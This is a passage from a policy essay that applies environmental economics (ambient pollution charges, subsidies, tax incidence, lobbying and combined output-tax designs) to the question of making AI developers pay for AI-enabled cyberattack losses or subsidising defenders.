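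But the bills might be smaller than they look. Karp (1998), in *Nonpoint Source Pollution Taxes and Excessive Tax Burden*, studied a tax rate that rises while pollution is above a target and falls while it is below. Firms then cut pollution partly to lower the future rate. This motive is stronger under an ambient charge, because each firm pays the rate on everyone's pollution, not just its own, and so saves more when the rate falls.

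Suppose five firms must limit their total emissions to 100 tons, and a fixed tax of $11 a ton would achieve this. In Karp's model, if the tax rate adjusts at a certain speed, a tax on each firm's own emissions settles at $9 a ton, so each firm pays $180 on its 20 tons. The ambient charge, which each firm pays on all 100 tons, settles at $1 a ton, so each pays $100. But if the rate adjusts half as fast, the ambient charge settles at $6 a ton and costs each firm $600, compared with $200 under the individual tax. Karp's result also describes an industry that has reached a steady state, and AI developers are unlikely to reach one between generations of models.

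### Would the threat of a charge be enough?

Segerson and Wu (2006), in *Nonpoint pollution control*, suggested letting polluters try to meet a target voluntarily. They pay nothing unless they miss it, in which case the government investigates their costs and imposes a permanent ambient charge on pollution above some cutoff. When the threat works, the government saves the cost of both the investigation and the charge.

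The cutoff has to be below the target. Suppose meeting the target costs each developer $100 million a year, and the interest rate is 5 percent. If the cutoff equals the target, developers can skip the first year, save $100 million, then comply from the second year on and never owe anything. If the cutoff is $10 million lower, each developer that skips the first year will owe $10 million a year forever, which is worth $200 million today, so it is better off complying from the start.

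This creates a smaller problem because each developer would now be willing to spend almost $105 million a year on precautions to avoid the charge. Another developer can therefore do slightly less than its share and leave the rest to the others. Developers might also all do nothing, because none will meet the whole target alone. Segerson and Wu show that a charge with its cutoff set at the target solves both problems if it also covers the first year's pollution. Every polluter then does its own share, and no other outcome is stable.

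Their model judges pollution on its average over a period, which leaves out the effect of bad weather. An average over a year or two might be good enough for everyday fraud and ransomware, but not for an attack with a 1 percent chance of happening each year. Developers who had kept every promise could be unlucky and trigger a permanent charge, while careless ones would probably get through a decade without missing the target.

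### What happened in experiments?

In a typical laboratory experiment, students play firms that earn more by polluting more, but the experimenter charges everyone for the group's total pollution. According to Segerson's review, the results mostly agree with the theory. Proportional charges bring a group's total pollution close to the best level, and tend to work better than fixed fines or rewards. Even when a group meets its target, some members often do less than their share.

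Cochard, Willinger and Xepapadeas (2005), in *Efficiency of nonpoint source pollution instruments*, tested four policies against a control session with no regulation, in an experiment where participants also suffered from the pollution. An ambient charge and a tax on polluting inputs were both very efficient and reliable, and a group fine was fairly good. But when the charge also paid participants for keeping pollution below the target, they ended up worse off than with no policy. Athanassoglou notes that other experiments found such schemes effective and that economists don't fully understand the difference, although collusion seems to be an important part of it. The rebates in the table could have the same problem, because they pay developers in quiet years. If the government refused to pay out in those years, it would have to recalculate the rate, because developers would gain nothing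 from reducing harm further once their bills reached zero.

Letting polluters talk to each other can make group penalties work better or worse. *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters* (Suter, Vossler and colleagues, 2008) tested charges based on the total damage. Groups that couldn't talk polluted about as much as was best for society, while groups that could talk polluted considerably less, as the collusion argument predicts. *Communication and Incentive Mechanisms Based on Group Performance* (Vossler, Poe and colleagues, 2006) found that communication made fixed fines work better because it helped members coordinate on meeting the target. In *Nonpoint source pollution*, an experiment on a charge divided by the number of firms, participants who could talk freely reduced their emissions.

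Students may not behave like companies, so Suter and Vossler (2014), in *Towards an Understanding of The Performance of Ambient Tax Mechanisms*, ran the same experiment with students and with dairy farmers from upstate New York, with firms of different sizes and some random pollution. Student groups and farmer groups both complied overall. But farmers who played small firms polluted less than students in the same role, and farmers who played large firms tended to pollute more. These departures from the theory were linked to what the farmers believed about farming and water pollution, and to what they knew about their neighbors. That supports Cabe and Herriges, and suggests that an AI developer's opinion of its own model would affect how it responded to an ambient tax.

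### Has any government used one?

No government seems to have adopted Segerson's proportional charge in its pure form, but some have come close. Karp lists Florida's Everglades Forever Act, which raises a tax on land if total phosphorus doesn't fall enough, and a policy that taxes dairies near Lake Okeechobee if the water misses its quality goals. Some fisheries have also faced group penalties. Hawaii's swordfish fleet shared a limit on how many sea turtles it could catch by accident, and under such limits the whole fishery typically closes once the boats reach the total.

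Segerson's review finds that most studies of real programs involve fixed rewards or penalties of this kind, so proportional charges, which did well in the laboratory, have had little testing outside it. *Grantee Research Project Results*, a report on work that the US Environmental Protection Agency funded, describes a group enforcement scheme that researchers tested with farmers in several watersheds. The researchers still needed money to put it into practice.

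### Is cyber harm like fertilizer in a lake?

A regulator can sample a lake every week to measure pollution. The closest equivalent for cybercrime is voluntary reports, and the government would have to decide which of them to count.

It could use all reported losses. The FBI's total rose by about $4.3 billion in 2025, so without a larger rebate, each of the five developers would have owed $4.3 billion more than the year before, even if AI had little to do with the increase. In theory, charging developers for losses they can't influence doesn't distort their incentives, because they owe that amount whatever they do. In practice, the share of the bill they can influence might be so small that they treat the whole bill as a tax on being an AI company.

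The government could instead base the charge only on losses that involved AI, which totaled $893 million in complaints to the FBI. But many victims can't know whether the person who deceived them used AI. If only half of the harm shows up in the data, a charge of $1 per recorded dollar of loss gives developers half the right incentive. The government could double the rate if it knew the missing share and that share stayed constant, but in Germany the proportion of firms that could confirm a successful attack fell by 20 percentage points in one year. All the developers would also pay less if victims reported less.

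One advantage of charging for all losses is that it automatically rewards developers for helping defenders. If a developer's model prevents $200 million of losses, the total and the developer's bill both fall by $200 million. The government doesn't have to estimate the benefit, but the developer is still rewarded twice for any protection it has sold.

Unlike the random weather that affects a lake, a human attacker can study the developers' safeguards and look for a way around them. The attacker also decides how large each loss will be. If the charge had covered October's Binance theft, five developers would have paid a total of $19 billion for a net loss of $3.8 billion, although nobody has found evidence that AI agents carried out the theft. A hostile government could even see the charge as a way to make one theft hurt several American companies.

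### How often do investigators identify the model?

None of this would be necessary if investigators could usually name the model behind an attack. There seems to be no published figure for how often they can. The known cases suggest that identification depends heavily on the developer. The public learned that spies had used Claude in 2025 because Anthropic found the activity on its own service and disclosed it. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was running the agents itself. In the Binance case, Roberts had only the speed of the theft as evidence, which can't distinguish one company's model from another's.

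An attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own computer leaves no record with the model's developer. Identified cases are therefore likely to involve developers that keep records, look for misuse and report it. A charge based only on identified cases would fall hardest on those developers and give them a reason to look less carefully. An ambient charge avoids this bias because a developer's bill doesn't depend on whether anyone traces harm to its model.

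The ambient charge also works well for attacks that use several models. Suppose a gang uses one model to write convincing emails and another to write the exploit, and needs both to steal $100 million. A court would have to divide the blame between the two developers. If it split the loss equally, each would owe $50 million, so neither would spend $60 million on a safeguard that would have stopped the theft. Under the ambient charge, each would owe the full $100 million, so either would be willing to spend the $60 million.

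### What if attackers use models that nobody can charge?

Leakage happens when a harmful activity moves to places or suppliers that a charge doesn't reach. A factory might move abroad to escape a carbon tax, but an attacker can download an open-weight model or use a foreign one without moving.

Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn, researchers at Georgetown University, argue in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) that restrictions on powerful models can only be temporary. They cite the export controls that the US government imposed on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and later revoked. They also cite GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which early research suggested might match the leading American models at cyber tasks. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated a larger but still short gap in *Open-weight AI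 models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

Suppose a charge leads a developer to withhold a capability that would do $300 million of harm a year. If attackers get the same capability from an open-weight model six and a half months later, the charge prevents about $160 million of harm in total. The developer's legitimate customers would also lose the capability for those months, and some might switch permanently to the untaxed model.

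A delay that repeats with every generation of models is worth more than that. If better models raise annual harm by $600 million each year, keeping attackers six months behind lowers each year's harm by $300 million. But attackers can use the best model the charge doesn't cover, so a charge on American developers can't keep them further behind than that model is. If open-weight developers catch up completely, the charge stops reducing harm and only raises costs for the companies that still pay it.

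Another problem with an ambient charge is that losses from untaxed models count toward the total. If those models cause $600 million of $1 billion in harm, the five developers pay mostly for attacks they couldn't have prevented. The government could raise their rebates, but it would need to know how much of the harm untaxed models caused, which investigators struggle to determine.

The value of a delay also depends on what defenders do with it. Maintainers have been patching about 100 of the flaws in Anthropic's public count each month. At that rate, in six and a half months they would fix about 650 of the 4,458 still open in November, or roughly 15 percent.

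### Do defender subsidies avoid the problem?

A patched server resists an attack whether the attacker used Claude, GLM-5.2 or no AI at all. The government can pay for the patch without finding a culprit, and an attacker can't get around it by switching to a foreign model. Ji and Lohn conclude that "the only long-term solution is to invest in defense", and add that many of the most urgent fixes have nothing to do with AI. They are right that defense lasts longest, but a temporary limit can still be worth having if it costs less than the harm it prevents.

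The government could also offer group incentives to defenders, who are easy to identify. If ten clinics share a network, it could pay them all a bonus once every clinic has installed its urgent patches. The stronger clinics would then have a reason to help the weakest. But a clinic that expects another to fail might give up, as with the fixed fine. Segerson's review reports that in field experiments with farmers, miners and villagers, groups did better when they had trust, good leaders and open communication, and when the first targets were easy.

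Measuring what a subsidy achieves is nearly as hard as measuring what a model did. Suppose the government picks 1,000 clinics by lottery for a subsidy and compares them with 1,000 others. Each group would normally suffer 20 breaches a year. The next year, the subsidized clinics have 15 and the others have 25. The subsidy appears to have prevented 10 breaches. But the total is still 40, so five attacks may only have shifted from the subsidized clinics to the unsubsidized ones.

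A comparison with the previous year would reveal the shift only if the total number of attacks had stayed constant, and it has probably been rising. Ayres and Levitt could detect the effect of hidden car trackers by comparing whole cities, because car thieves mostly work close to home. A ransomware gang can attack a clinic anywhere, so a comparison group unaffected by the subsidy is hard to find.

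## Who ends up paying, and what does each lever cost the state?

If the government gives clinics vouchers for security work while technicians are scarce, the technicians can raise their prices and take part of the subsidy. Similarly, an AI developer can pass part of a charge on to its customers. The final split is called the incidence of the tax or subsidy, and it doesn't depend on who officially pays or receives the money.

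### What decides the split?

Whoever can more easily change what they do bears less of a tax and gains less from a subsidy. In a competitive market, for a small tax or subsidy,

buyers' share = supply response ÷ (supply response + demand response)

where each response is the percentage change in quantity when the price changes by 1 percent.

If a 1 percent rise in price makes clinics want 1 percent less security work and technicians offer 3 percent more, clinics gain 75 cents of each dollar of subsidy. But nobody can train many technicians in a few months. If the same price rise makes technicians offer only 0.25 percent more work, clinics gain 20 cents and technicians gain 80. Some incident-response firms were already turning victims away in October, so a large subsidy introduced quickly would probably raise prices a lot.

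In the earlier factory example, anyone could open or close a factory, so in the long run the tax raised the price by $3.20 a unit. That was exactly enough to cover the tax and the cleanup, and customers paid all of it. An AI developer might not be able to pass on the full tax. Customers who can switch to a free open-weight model won't pay much more, so the developer would bear most of the tax. A bank that has built its systems around one developer's model would pay a larger share.

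### Can equally good policies produce different losers?

*A Framework to Compare Environmental Policies* (Fullerton, 2001) compares eight policies that all cut pollution to the best level. The policies therefore bring society the same net gain and differ only in who receives it.

His diagram has no numbers, but an AI example can supply some. Suppose competing developers sell 100,000 subscriptions a year to a model with hacking features, at a price that just covers their costs. Each additional subscription does more harm than the one before, and the best number for society is 50,000. At that point, one more subscription would do $2,000 of harm and be worth $2,000 more to its buyer than it costs to supply. If demand and harm both follow straight lines, the yearly gains and losses in millions of dollars are:

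| Policy | Customers | Developers | Government | Victims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge of $2,000 per subscription, or permits sold at auction | −150 | 0 | +100 | +150 | +100 |
| Payment of $2,000 for each subscription not sold | −150 | +200 | −100 | +150 | +100 |
| Free permits, or a legal limit on sales | −150 | +100 | 0 | +150 | +100 |
| Legal limit with a price freeze | −50 | 0 | 0 | +150 | +100 |
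| Victims can forbid sales, so developers pay them | −150 | 0 to +50 | 0 | +200 to +250 | +100 |
| Developers can sell freely, so victims pay them to sell less | −150 | +100 to +250 | 0 | 0 to +150 | +100 |

Customers lose $150 million in most rows because the remaining 50,000 subscriptions cost $2,000 more each and other customers go without. The government collects the extra $100 million from the higher price under the charge, while developers keep it under free permits. When the government pays developers to sell less, developers keep the higher price and get another $100 million from taxpayers. Fullerton remarks that this pays companies to cut production together and raise the price, which antitrust law normally forbids. The row for this payment assumes that newcomers can't claim it. In the factory example they could, so the price fell instead.

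With the price frozen, 50,000 subscriptions are too few for everyone who wants one at the old price. People could waste up to $100 million in time and money competing for them, which would cancel customers' whole gain from the freeze.

The result that developers bear none of the charge's cost is a long-run one. Fullerton admits that most noneconomists think it is "completely wrong", since industries fight such taxes hard. He explains that companies fight them because they lose money while they adjust, by selling equipment at a loss and laying off workers. The model leaves out these losses.

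None of the eight policies pays victims to defend themselves. With a defender subsidy, customers keep their subscriptions and developers keep their sales, while taxpayers pay for the protection. People who think polluters should pay may find that unfair, but charging a company for past pollution can also miss the people who benefited from it. Fullerton points out that a competitive company may have passed the benefit on to its customers through lower prices, and that its current shareholders may have bought their shares later. A charge on future harm avoids this problem.

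### Who gains and loses from cyber policy?

Surnow expects the heaviest losses from AI-powered attacks to fall on small companies and on foreign ones, which may not get the best American defensive models. Weak security could become another barrier to entry and leave more of the market to large companies. An American charge that made models safer would also help foreign victims, and foreign customers would pay part of it. An American subsidy for American hospitals would do little for hospitals abroad, and attackers might even target those hospitals instead.

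Security vendors gain from a subsidy but may lose from a charge, because a drop in attacks would reduce their sales. Surnow notes that shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and several other security companies rose in the months after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Investors apparently expected the new threat to bring in more business than AI would take away.

Part of an insured company's gain from a defense subsidy depends on whether its insurer lowers the premium. Suppose a subsidized defense cuts a clinic's expected claims by $4,000 a year, and insurers set premiums 35 percent above expected claims. Competition should lower the clinic's premium by $5,400. But if the insurer can't check whether the defense works, it may keep charging the old premium, and the subsidy will raise the insurer's profits.

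A developer can also sell both the capability that raises the risk and the defense against it. Surnow calls Anthropic both the largest threat to cybersecurity and the primary solution, and says that its valuation and the demand for Claude have boomed since Mythos came out. That doesn't prove that fear caused the boom, since a more capable model also sells for other reasons, but a developer does have an incentive to sell both.

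Suppose a new hacking feature would earn a developer $80 million. It would also cause $100 million of losses from successful attacks, and lead frightened companies to spend $60 million more on defense, $40 million of which would be profit for the same developer. Society would lose $40 million:

$80 million + $40 million − $100 million − $60 million = −$40 million

If the government charges the developer only for successful attacks, the developer earns $120 million, pays $100 million and releases the feature. The charge should be $160 million, because the $60 million that victims spend on protection is also harm. The developer would then lose $40 million, the same as society. If the state subsidized part of the cost of defense, the feature would be more profitable. Having vendors compete for the subsidized work would help by reducing the $40 million loss.

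### Should a company with market power pay less?

In 1969, the economist James Buchanan pointed out that a monopolist already sells too little, because it can earn more by keeping the price high. A pollution tax makes it sell even less.

Suppose a monopolist can sell Q = 100 − P units at a price of P dollars. Each unit costs $20 to make and does $10 of harm, so the best price for society is $30, and customers would buy 70 units at that price. Without a tax, the monopolist earns the most by charging $60 and selling 40 units. A tax equal to the harm would raise its price to $65 and cut its sales to 35. The five lost units were worth between $60 and $65 each to customers and would have cost society only $30 each, so the tax leaves society $162.50 worse off. To get the monopolist to sell 70 units, the government would have to pay it $60 a unit.

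According to *Effluent taxation in monopoly markets*, whether full taxation helps or hurts depends critically on how large the harm is compared with the monopolist's markup, the gap between price and cost.

A. H. Barnett worked out the best rate in 1980 for companies that can also clean up. Simpson (1995), in *Optimal Pollution Taxation in a Cournot Duopoly*, gives a version that amounts to

best charge per $1 of harm = $1 − (markup on lost sales ÷ harm prevented)

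where both quantities are the effects of a slightly higher rate, and the markup is the price minus the seller's cost of supplying one more unit, including the charge. Suppose a slightly higher charge prevents $100 of harm, mostly through better safeguards, and costs the developer sales with a total markup of $15. The best rate is then 85 cents per dollar of harm. A token tax, which doesn't reward safeguards, might prevent only $20 of harm for the same lost sales, and the best rate would then be 25 cents. Market power is therefore a much better argument against a token tax than against a charge that safeguards can reduce.

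The leading AI developers might sell too little or too much. There are few of them, and they may charge well above the cost of answering one more request to recover the cost of training. Barnett's argument then applies even if they make no profit overall, because it concerns the markup. But a customer with a flat monthly subscription pays nothing for an extra request, so may use the model too much. A developer that sells below cost to win customers also sells too much, which would call for a charge above marginal damage.

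Simpson found another reason for a higher charge. When two companies with different costs share a market, a pollution tax can shift production to the more efficient one, and this gain can outweigh the loss from lower total output. With AI, a charge might shift customers to the developer with better safeguards. The companies that supply pollution control may also have market power, and *The Pigouvian Tax Rule in the Presence of an Eco-Industry* finds that the best tax depends on their power relative to the polluters'. If security vendors set excessive prices for safeguards, the state needs a higher charge to get developers to buy them.

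*Second-Best Taxation for a Polluting Monopoly with Abatement Investment* (Martín-Herrán and Rubio, 2018) has the least favorable result for a tax. It models a monopolist whose pollution builds up over time and who can invest in cleanup equipment. If each additional ton does more harm than the last, the best tax in the simulations eventually turns into a subsidy, however serious the damage. But a constant tax is best in the model if each ton does the same harm and that harm is large enough. Cyber harm doesn't build up like carbon in the air, so I wouldn't apply the result directly to AI.

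Simpson concluded that economists can justify a tax rate above or below marginal damage by changing their assumptions, but can rarely tell which assumptions fit a given industry. He suggested that a tax equal to marginal damage may be the best rule in practice. That seems sensible for AI too, because estimates of the harm are so uncertain.

### How much does a dollar of extra defense cost?

A subsidy costs more than the government pays out, because the taxes that fund it usually discourage some work or investment. Economists call the total cost of raising one more dollar the marginal cost of public funds. If it is $1.30, a $1 billion subsidy costs taxpayers the equivalent of $1.3 billion.

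Suppose the $1 billion pays for defenses, and the recipients would have bought four fifths of them anyway. The state then gets $200 million of extra defense, at $5 for each extra dollar. The cost to society is lower, because the other $800 million only moves from taxpayers to the recipients. Society gives up the $200 million of resources that go into the new defense and the $300 million of damage from the tax, or $2.50 for each extra dollar. In general,

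cost to society per extra dollar = 1 + (0.30 ÷ share that is new)

| Share of subsidized defense that is new | State pays per extra $1 | Society gives up per extra $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $5.00 | $2.50 |
| 50% | $2.00 | $1.60 |
| 90% | $1.11 | $1.33 |

These numbers are illustrative, and the $1.30 is mostly a convention. In *Welfare Analysis Meets Causal Inference*, Finkelstein and Hendren (2020) call it a "smudge factor" that economists add at the end of a careful study, and joke that pessimists use $1.50. At $1.50, the cost to society in the top row would be $3.50.

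*The Marginal Cost of Public Funds* (Johansson and Kriström, 2025) notes that raising a dollar of tax revenue often costs society more than a dollar but can cost less, depending on which tax the government raises. It cites William Vickrey's 1950s estimate that covering the New York subway's deficit from city taxes cost $1.30 per dollar. A Canadian study, *What Does it Cost Society to Raise a Dollar of Tax Revenue?* (Dahlby, 2011), found that higher corporate income tax rates were the most costly source of revenue.

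No one seems to have measured additionality for cyber defense subsidies, meaning the share of subsidized spending that would not have happened otherwise. The closest figure is from Baksy and Caratelli's model, where only about 16 percent of the subsidized spending is new. Calel and colleagues' estimate for Indian wind farms implies that at most 48 percent of the approved carbon credits went to projects that would not have been built anyway. Neither figure applies directly to a clinic with no security staff, where additionality could be much higher.

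Finkelstein and Hendren suggest comparing policies by their marginal value of public funds:

what beneficiaries would pay for the policy ÷ its net cost to the government

A dollar of subsidy is worth a full dollar to an organization that would have bought the defense anyway, but almost nothing to one that a small subsidy only just persuaded to buy, because that organization was already nearly indifferent. In the $1 billion example, the existing buyers gain $800 million. Suppose the new defense is worth $120 million to its owners and $300 million to others, and saves the government $50 million in emergency aid. The benefits then total $1,220 million and the net cost to the government is $950 million, so each dollar of net cost yields about $1.28 in benefits. That is slightly less than the $1.30 it costs to raise the dollar.

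About two thirds of that value goes to organizations that would have protected themselves anyway. Voters may not mind if these are small clinics, but the same $1.28 looks much worse if they are large banks. Finkelstein and Hendren say that economists can measure such a trade-off but have no special authority to decide whether it is fair.

### What is the revenue from a charge worth?

A charge raises money for the state, $100 million a year in the subscription example. If the government used that to cut taxes that cost the economy 30 cents per dollar raised, society would seem to gain another $30 million. Economists call this the double dividend, because the charge would both reduce harm and improve the tax system.

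Most or all of that $30 million may not be real. A charge raises prices, so wages buy less and people have slightly less reason to work, as with an income tax. *Environmental and Distortionary Taxes in Perspective* (Jaeger, 2001) summarizes research concluding that the best environmental tax is therefore generally below marginal damage, even if the government uses all the revenue to cut other taxes.

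Who gets the money still matters a great deal. In the model from Fullerton and Metcalf (2002), *Cap and Trade Policies in the Presence of Monopoly and Distortionary Taxation*, a limit on pollution doesn't reduce work if the government collects the whole value of the permits and uses it to cut taxes on labor. If companies get the permits free, people work less, and the policy can do more harm than good. For AI, this is an argument for a charge or an auction instead of free permits, but not for a charge higher than the harm.

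A government also shouldn't rely on the revenue, because the charge raises less money as it reduces expected harm. If better screening cuts a developer's yearly bill by $30 million, the treasury loses that $30 million even though society is better off. Revenue would also fall if customers moved to untaxed open-weight models, and then the harm might not fall at all.

A tax that raises steady revenue tends to be a poor deterrent. Fullerton's example is an American tax that funded the cleanup of abandoned waste sites. It applied to every purchase of chemical ingredients, whether or not they became waste, so it gave factories no reason to produce less waste. The tax on ozone-depleting chemicals was closer to a corrective charge, because its rate rose with the harm each chemical did, and it did not finance a cleanup fund.

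### Which policies do industries prefer?

Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in 1975 that polluting industries prefer legal limits to taxes. In the subscription example, developers gain $100 million a year from a limit on sales because it raises the price without making them pay for the remaining harm. Victims gain the same $150 million under a limit or a charge, so they have no reason to prefer a charge. Customers bear the cost, but there are many of them and each loses little.

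As evidence for this, Fullerton cites Michael Maloney and Robert McCormick, who found that textile companies' share prices rose after the government introduced standards for cotton dust. AI developers may therefore support limits on access to powerful models both because the limits improve safety and because scarcity is profitable. Their support doesn't show whether a limit is better or worse than a charge.

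After the government chooses a tax or a subsidy, companies still lobby over the rate. Finkelshtain and Kislev modeled politicians who care about both public welfare and contributions from the polluting industry. Companies contribute only if doing so leaves them better off than they would be at the correct rate with no contributions, so the tax is set below marginal damage and the subsidy for cutting pollution is set above it.

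Suppose each unit does $10 of harm, and each dollar of tax or subsidy cuts sales by two units. Doing nothing costs society $100. If lobbying reduces the tax to $4, the loss is $36, so the weakened tax still helps in this setting. If lobbying raises the subsidy to $13, the loss is only $9, so the subsidy is better. But if lobbying raises the subsidy to $25, the loss is $225, which is worse than doing nothing.

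All this holds only while the number of companies is fixed. In the long run, the subsidy attracts new companies, as in the factory example, and pollution in Finkelshtain and Kislev's model ends up higher than it would be with no policy. The tax also becomes less efficient, because companies that each make the same political contribution grow too large in order to spread that cost.

Finkelshtain and Kislev assume that companies share the work of lobbying and want the same thing. A handful of AI developers could easily share the work, but they may not agree on what to lobby for. Simpson shows that one of two rivals may want a higher pollution tax if the tax would hurt the other more, and that the rate it asks for will usually be too high for customers and companies taken together. For the same reason, a developer with excellent safeguards might campaign for a charge.

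### Why do governments pay so often?

In *The Tragedy of the Carrots*, Galle (2012) argues that governments use subsidies too much. A penalty takes money from a small group that will fight it and spreads the benefit over everyone else, while a subsidy gives money to a small group and spreads the cost over everyone else. He finds the pressure to subsidize especially strong for local governments, and sees this as a reason to leave such policies to national governments.

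Some scholars accept subsidies as the best that politics allows. Galle compares this to giving in to blackmail, because companies learn that causing more harm, or withholding something useful, will get them a larger subsidy. An AI developer might put off safeguards it would otherwise have added, hoping the government will pay for them.

Galle also sees a surprisingly good, though less clear-cut, case for penalizing people who do too little good. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 clinics already install urgent patches on time. Paying $1,000 to every clinic that does so might persuade the other 2,000, but it would cost the state $10 million, or $5,000 for each clinic that changed. A $1,000 fine for failing to patch on time would give those 2,000 the same incentive, and the state would pay only for inspections.

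The fine works only for clinics that can patch. A clinic that can't find a technician would pay $1,000 and stay just as vulnerable. *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks* similarly argues that rewards can work better when lawmakers don't know what to expect of each person. A government could reasonably fine a large hospital for failing to patch while paying a village clinic to do it.

Subsidies may also make later regulation easier. Legal Planet's *Carrots Are More Durable Than Sticks* (2024) cites research finding that subsidies help clean industries grow and that these industries then support stricter rules. In *The Law and Economics of Subsidies* (2025), Driesen and Popp accept that subsidies are generally less efficient than carbon pricing and cost governments money, but think they may lead to further support for green technology. However, the durability of subsidies is doubtful.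 Legal Planet's example was the Inflation Reduction Act, and in July 2025 Congress ended or cut short many of its clean-energy tax credits.

The argument fits cyber defense less well than clean energy. Solar manufacturers gain when the government taxes coal because coal competes with them, but cyber defense companies gain nothing when a charge makes attacks rarer. Some of the largest of these companies may also be the AI developers who would have to pay the charge. If subsidies help cyber defense companies grow, they will probably lobby for more subsidies. Hospitals and insurers have a better reason to want a charge, since they pay when attacks succeed.

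## Do the two levers work better together?

A hospital could reasonably want both a charge that makes attacks rarer and a subsidy that helps it withstand the rest. The charge addresses AI developers' disregard for the harm their models do to others, while the subsidy addresses defenders' disregard for the protection they give others. A government usually needs a separate instrument for each problem, because a rate that fixes one will fix the other only by chance.

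But a charge can sometimes make the subsidy unnecessary. Suppose a defense costs a clinic $5,000 a year, saves it $4,000 and saves its neighbors $3,000. The clinic won't buy it without a subsidy. Then the government introduces a charge, and developers improve their safeguards, which prevents some of the attacks.

| Attacks the charge prevents | Defense saves the clinic | Defense saves neighbors | Society's gain from the defense | Subsidy needed |
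|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 | just over $1,000 |
| One fifth | $3,200 | $2,400 | $600 | just over $1,800 |
| Half | $2,000 | $1,500 | −$1,500 | none, as the defense isn't worth buying |

If the charge prevents half of the attacks, it is enough on its own. If it prevents a fifth, the subsidy still helps, but it is worth less to society and costs the state more than it would without the charge, because the clinic has less reason of its own to buy the defense.

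A charge alone is also enough when defenders keep the whole benefit of their defenses, since they then buy the right amount without a subsidy. But a charge doesn't affect attackers who use models it doesn't cover, so it leaves the case for subsidizing defense against them unchanged.

### Can a government tax pollution it can't measure?

Combining a tax with a subsidy can also replace a corrective charge that nobody can enforce. A farmer can clear a forest without leaving any record of the trees, and a factory can dump waste at night. Several economists therefore recommended subsidizing the clean alternative, because there is usually an invoice for it. Fullerton and Mohr (2002), in *Suggested Subsidies are Sub-optimal Unless Combined with an Output Tax*, point out that the sale of the finished product is invoiced too, so the government can also tax that.

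Like a pollution tax, a cleanup subsidy makes each unit of the product cleaner, but it also lowers the product's price and so can expand the industry. A tax on output pushes the price back up.

The factory example shows how the pair can match a pollution tax exactly. Suppose the government pays each factory $30 for installing the $12 cleanup equipment, which prevents that much harm, and taxes each of its 10 units at $5, the harm that a dirty unit does. With production at $100, a factory's costs are then

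$100 + $12 − $30 + $50 = $132

This is the same as under the emissions tax, so the price is again $13.20 and the industry again emits 27.2 tons. Officials need to know what a typical factory emits with and without the equipment, but they don't need to measure each factory's emissions.

Fullerton and Mohr prove a similar result for deforestation, then calculate how much the second instrument adds in a model of toxic waste with 10,000 firms. Legal disposal costs a firm $30 a barrel, while a barrel dumped illegally costs society $255. The fine for dumping is $765, but the firm best at hiding has a 1.4 percent chance of being caught, so its expected fine is $10.71.

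| | No policy | Best subsidy alone | Same subsidy plus output tax | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy for legal disposal | 0 | 35% | 35% | 64% |
| Tax on output | 0 | 0 | 110% | 180% |
| Barrels dumped illegally | 2,241 | 1,307 | 623 | 0 |
| Total barrels of waste | 10,841 | 15,685 | 7,470 | 10,004 |
| Gain to society | | $155,000 | $347,000 | $514,000 |

The subsidy alone leads many firms to stop dumping, but it also makes waste cheaper, and total waste rises by 45 percent. Even legal waste does some harm, which limits how large the subsidy should be. If the government also taxes output to hold waste down, it can raise the subsidy until legal disposal costs firms only $10.71, at which point nobody dumps. The gain is more than three times as large as with the subsidy alone.

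A tax of 180 percent is high. The revenue figures imply that these firms spend 30 percent of their sales on waste disposal, far more than most industries spend on pollution. Fullerton and Mohr see no reason to expect the same numbers elsewhere. They do cite a study of car pollution in which adding a gasoline tax to a subsidy for cleaner cars made the gain 3.5 times as large.

### Would the pair work for AI?

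The AI version would tax use and pay developers for safeguards that officials can inspect. This would fix the main flaw in a token tax. In the earlier example, a tax of 50 cents per million tokens gave a developer no reason to spend $10 million on screening that would prevent $30 million of its model's $50 million of expected harm. If the government also pays $30 million for the screening, the developer gains $20 million by introducing it. Its net payment to the government is then $20 million, equal to the expected harm that remains.

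The levy would do little to limit growth in output, because the subsidy would cause little growth. If the developer sells 100 trillion tokens at $10 per million, it brings in $1 billion. A $30 million payment for $10 million of screening lowers its net costs by $20 million, or about 2 percent of that revenue. Fullerton and Mohr note that the effect on output is negligible when pollution control is a tiny part of an industry's costs. For AI, the levy matters mainly because it makes someone pay for the remaining harm.

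The analogy between pollution and AI fails in several places. Officials can see that a developer has installed a screening system, but the developer decides how strict it is. A lenient filter would earn the same $30 million and annoy fewer customers. Screening is also only one of many safeguards. If production uses several clean inputs, the government has to subsidize each of them, and a developer paid only for filters might neglect to check who its customers are.

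A uniform tax would also treat very different models alike. Suppose one developer's model does $10 million of harm a year and another's does $90 million, with equal sales. At 50 cents per million tokens, each developer pays $50 million, which is $40 million more than the harm from the safer model and $40 million less than the harm from the riskier one. Fullerton and Mohr argue that even a uniform subsidy and tax together do better than the uniform subsidy alone, but that is a weak test if customers can switch to the riskier model.

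The most serious gap is output that nobody sells, because it leaves no invoice to tax. Fullerton and Mohr mention subsistence farmers, who eat what they grow. A gang that runs an open-weight model on its own computers is in the same position. The investor Mark Cuban's proposed token tax would exempt open-source models and AI that people run on their own devices, according to Digital Today. The exemption is sensible if the aim is to protect innovation, but a tax meant to reduce cyber risk would then miss some of the models that are hardest to control.

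Policy needs a different adjustment when firms have market power. A tax on emissions penalizes production and rewards cleanup at the same rate, but a dominant company may already produce too little. *Efficiency-Inducing Policy for Polluting Oligopolists* (Martín-Herrán and Rubio, 2023) separates the two rates by taxing output and subsidizing cleanup. If a unit does $10 of harm and market power justifies a $4 discount, the government taxes each unit at $6 but still pays $10 for each $10 of harm avoided. If firms have enough market power, the output tax can become a subsidy. It is more likely to remain a tax when damage is high, cleanup is effective and more firms compete.

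### Should a charge come with research subsidies?

Climate economists have a well-known argument for using both levers at once. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy with a dirty sector and a clean one, where researchers choose which technology to improve. They tend to choose the one that is already ahead, because its market is bigger and there is more to build on. In the model, the best policy combines a carbon tax with a subsidy for clean research. A carbon tax alone could redirect research, but it would have to be higher than the damage from carbon justifies.

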